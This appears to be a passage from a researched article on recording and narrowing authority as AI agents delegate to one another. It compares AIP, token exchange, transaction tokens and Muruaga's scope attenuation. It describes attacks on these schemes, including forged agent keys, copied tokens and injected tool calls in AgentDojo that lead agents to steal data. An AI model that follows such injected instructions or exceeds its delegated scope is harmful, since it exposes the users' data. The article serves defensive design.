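The protocol rejects an empty reason but can't verify that a reason is true, so the reason is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. An agent may also add a final block reporting the result and cost of its work, but by default this report is unverified too.

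Prakash's walkthrough ends at the MCP server. To reach the file store, cleanup-agent has to delegate to files-mcp, as in block 2, and the file store has to support the protocol. If the assistant instead hands its token to cleanup-agent without adding a block, the chain ends at desk-assistant. Someone who copies an AIP token may also be able to use it until it expires.

Two further weaknesses affect attribution. An orchestrator generates the key pair for each short-lived sub-agent it starts, so a dishonest orchestrator could keep the private key and sign as the sub-agent. Long-lived agents publish their public keys in a signed document on their own website. Prakash argues that the signature exposes a forged document, but this works only if the verifier already has the real key. If the verifier takes the key from the document itself, an attacker who controls the website could publish a new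 key, sign the document with it and then sign blocks in the agent's name.

Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds, but not an agent that delegated more often than allowed or one that gave no reason, because the JWTs in the comparison had no rules about either. The results show that AIP enforces its own rules, but repeating each attack adds little evidence about other attacks. Prakash did not compare AIP with OAuth tokens that have nested actors.

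AIP's overhead was small. A token with five delegations took up less than 2.5 kilobytes, and AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, most of which went to two language-model calls. All the tests ran on one machine, and Prakash had not deployed AIP in production.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let a holder add restrictions, such as an earlier expiry time, without recording who added them. A macaroon can therefore limit cleanup-agent without naming it. Prakash adds that any service that can verify a macaroon also has the secret needed to forge one, which makes the macaroon weaker evidence against anyone else.

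Before AIP, South, Marro and colleagues proposed signed credentials for agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The credentials extend OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, and link an agent to a person and a set of permissions. A service could use them to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for Alice. It would also need a link for each later delegation to reconstruct the whole path.

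The table compares the designs on the same request.

| Design | Parties in the file store's entry | Whom it must trust | If one program does not take part | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with actors | Alice and all three programs | Authorization server | Its name is missing, with no sign of a gap | Published standard, actor claim optional |
| Central gateway | From a service account alone to Alice and the agents | Gateway and login service | Calls around the gateway are missing from its log | In production at one company |
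| Transaction tokens | Alice and files-mcp, plus one agent with Raut's extension | Transaction token service and requesting programs | The call fails if the token is compulsory; otherwise the link is lost | Draft near submission |
| Horton | Cleanup-agent, and the assistant that introduced it | Each party's keys | The program that relays the request takes responsibility | Research design |
| AIP | Alice and all three programs | Every signer and the source of its key | The chain ends at the last program to receive a block | Prototype |

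### Why a recorded chain does not limit the agents

A file store could have a record of every agent in a chain and still let the last one do too much. Muruaga distinguishes recording a delegation from attenuating it, which means reducing the authority at each step. The nested actor claims in the first example would be the same whether cleanup-agent could delete one draft or every file in Alice's account.

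Muruaga's design has trusted software outside the agents calculate the reduction. A scope S has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the data classes it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When authority passes to another agent, the software combines the sender's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

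The agent keeps only the permissions found in both scopes, and all the prohibitions found in either. Suppose the assistant may read, delete and email files in the folders "drafts" and "invoices", but may not both read and email in the same session. Cleanup-agent's role allows it to read and delete files in "drafts" and "logos". After the handover, cleanup-agent may read and delete files in "drafts" only. The ban on combining reading with email still applies to cleanup-agent and to any agent that receives authority from it.

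AIP also prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but the delegating agent chooses how much to pass on, so a careless orchestrator can pass on everything it received. In Muruaga's design, the role sets a limit that the orchestrator can't remove.

The list of prohibited combinations addresses a risk that remains even with a complete chain of names. Suppose scan-agent reads the payroll file and another sub-agent emails the file's contents outside the company. Each request could have a valid token, a correct chain and sufficient permission. Software can detect the violation only by comparing the second action with the session's history.

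Muruaga tested the restrictions by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on whether a language model resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks and attacks, the restrictions reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to 0% in all four domains. They also blocked legitimate work, lowering the agents' task performance by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

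These results concern damage rather than attribution, though the design also blocks any action it cannot record. The operator must trust the login service, the policy software and the audit store. The guarantees assume that the list of prohibited combinations is complete, and the main threat model covers an attacker who controls only one agent or tool.

### Logs that keep only the subject

If the file store logs only the subject, its entry is the same as with token passthrough, even if the token carried a complete and correctly narrowed chain. The other names may still be recorded elsewhere, but the entry gives an investigator no ID for finding them. If there is no room for the whole chain, developers could at least log the token ID or transaction ID. An investigator could then get the other names from the server that issued the token, if it keeps its records long enough.

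Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services to log complete transaction tokens, because someone who reads the log might reuse them. A service may instead log the token's contents without the signature, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint that the issuer can match with its own records. Any personal data in the contents still needs protection.

### Is there a standard for the whole chain?

In *AI Identity* (April 2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that no production-ready standard traces a chain of agents back to a person in a way that every service along the chain can verify. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries an explicit, verifiable chain, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company has a permission called "edit" and another has one called "files.delete", software can't tell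 whether the second is narrower than the first.

South wrote in the OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025 that OAuth works well within one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross domains or work long after the user has left. South also warned that chains of sub-agents lack clear ways to narrow permissions.

The claim by Otsuka and colleagues is too broad when applied to a single company. RFC 8693 defines a chain of actors, and every service that trusts the same authorization server can verify that server's signature. In August, Kumar and colleagues described a gateway that uses this standard in production, but their example token contains only one agent, and they report no results for longer chains. They show that the components work, but not that companies routinely record every sub-agent.

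The claim still holds between companies. A transaction token is valid only in its own trust domain, and the companion proposal for crossing domains was still a draft, at version 17, in July 2026. Otsuka and colleagues also examined an IETF draft that combines several existing standards for agents, whose security section still read "TODO Security".

A newer survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* by Zhou and Zhang (2026), similarly finds that MCP and A2A standardise endpoint authentication and broad permissions, while proposals such as AIP tie authority to specific operations. The survey does not show that any of these proposals has become a common standard.

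If Alice's employer runs the authorization server, files-mcp and the file store, it can already record a verifiable chain by requiring each agent to exchange its token and each service to log the actors. If another company runs the file store, the two companies must first agree on which issuers to trust, how to identify agents and what each permission means.
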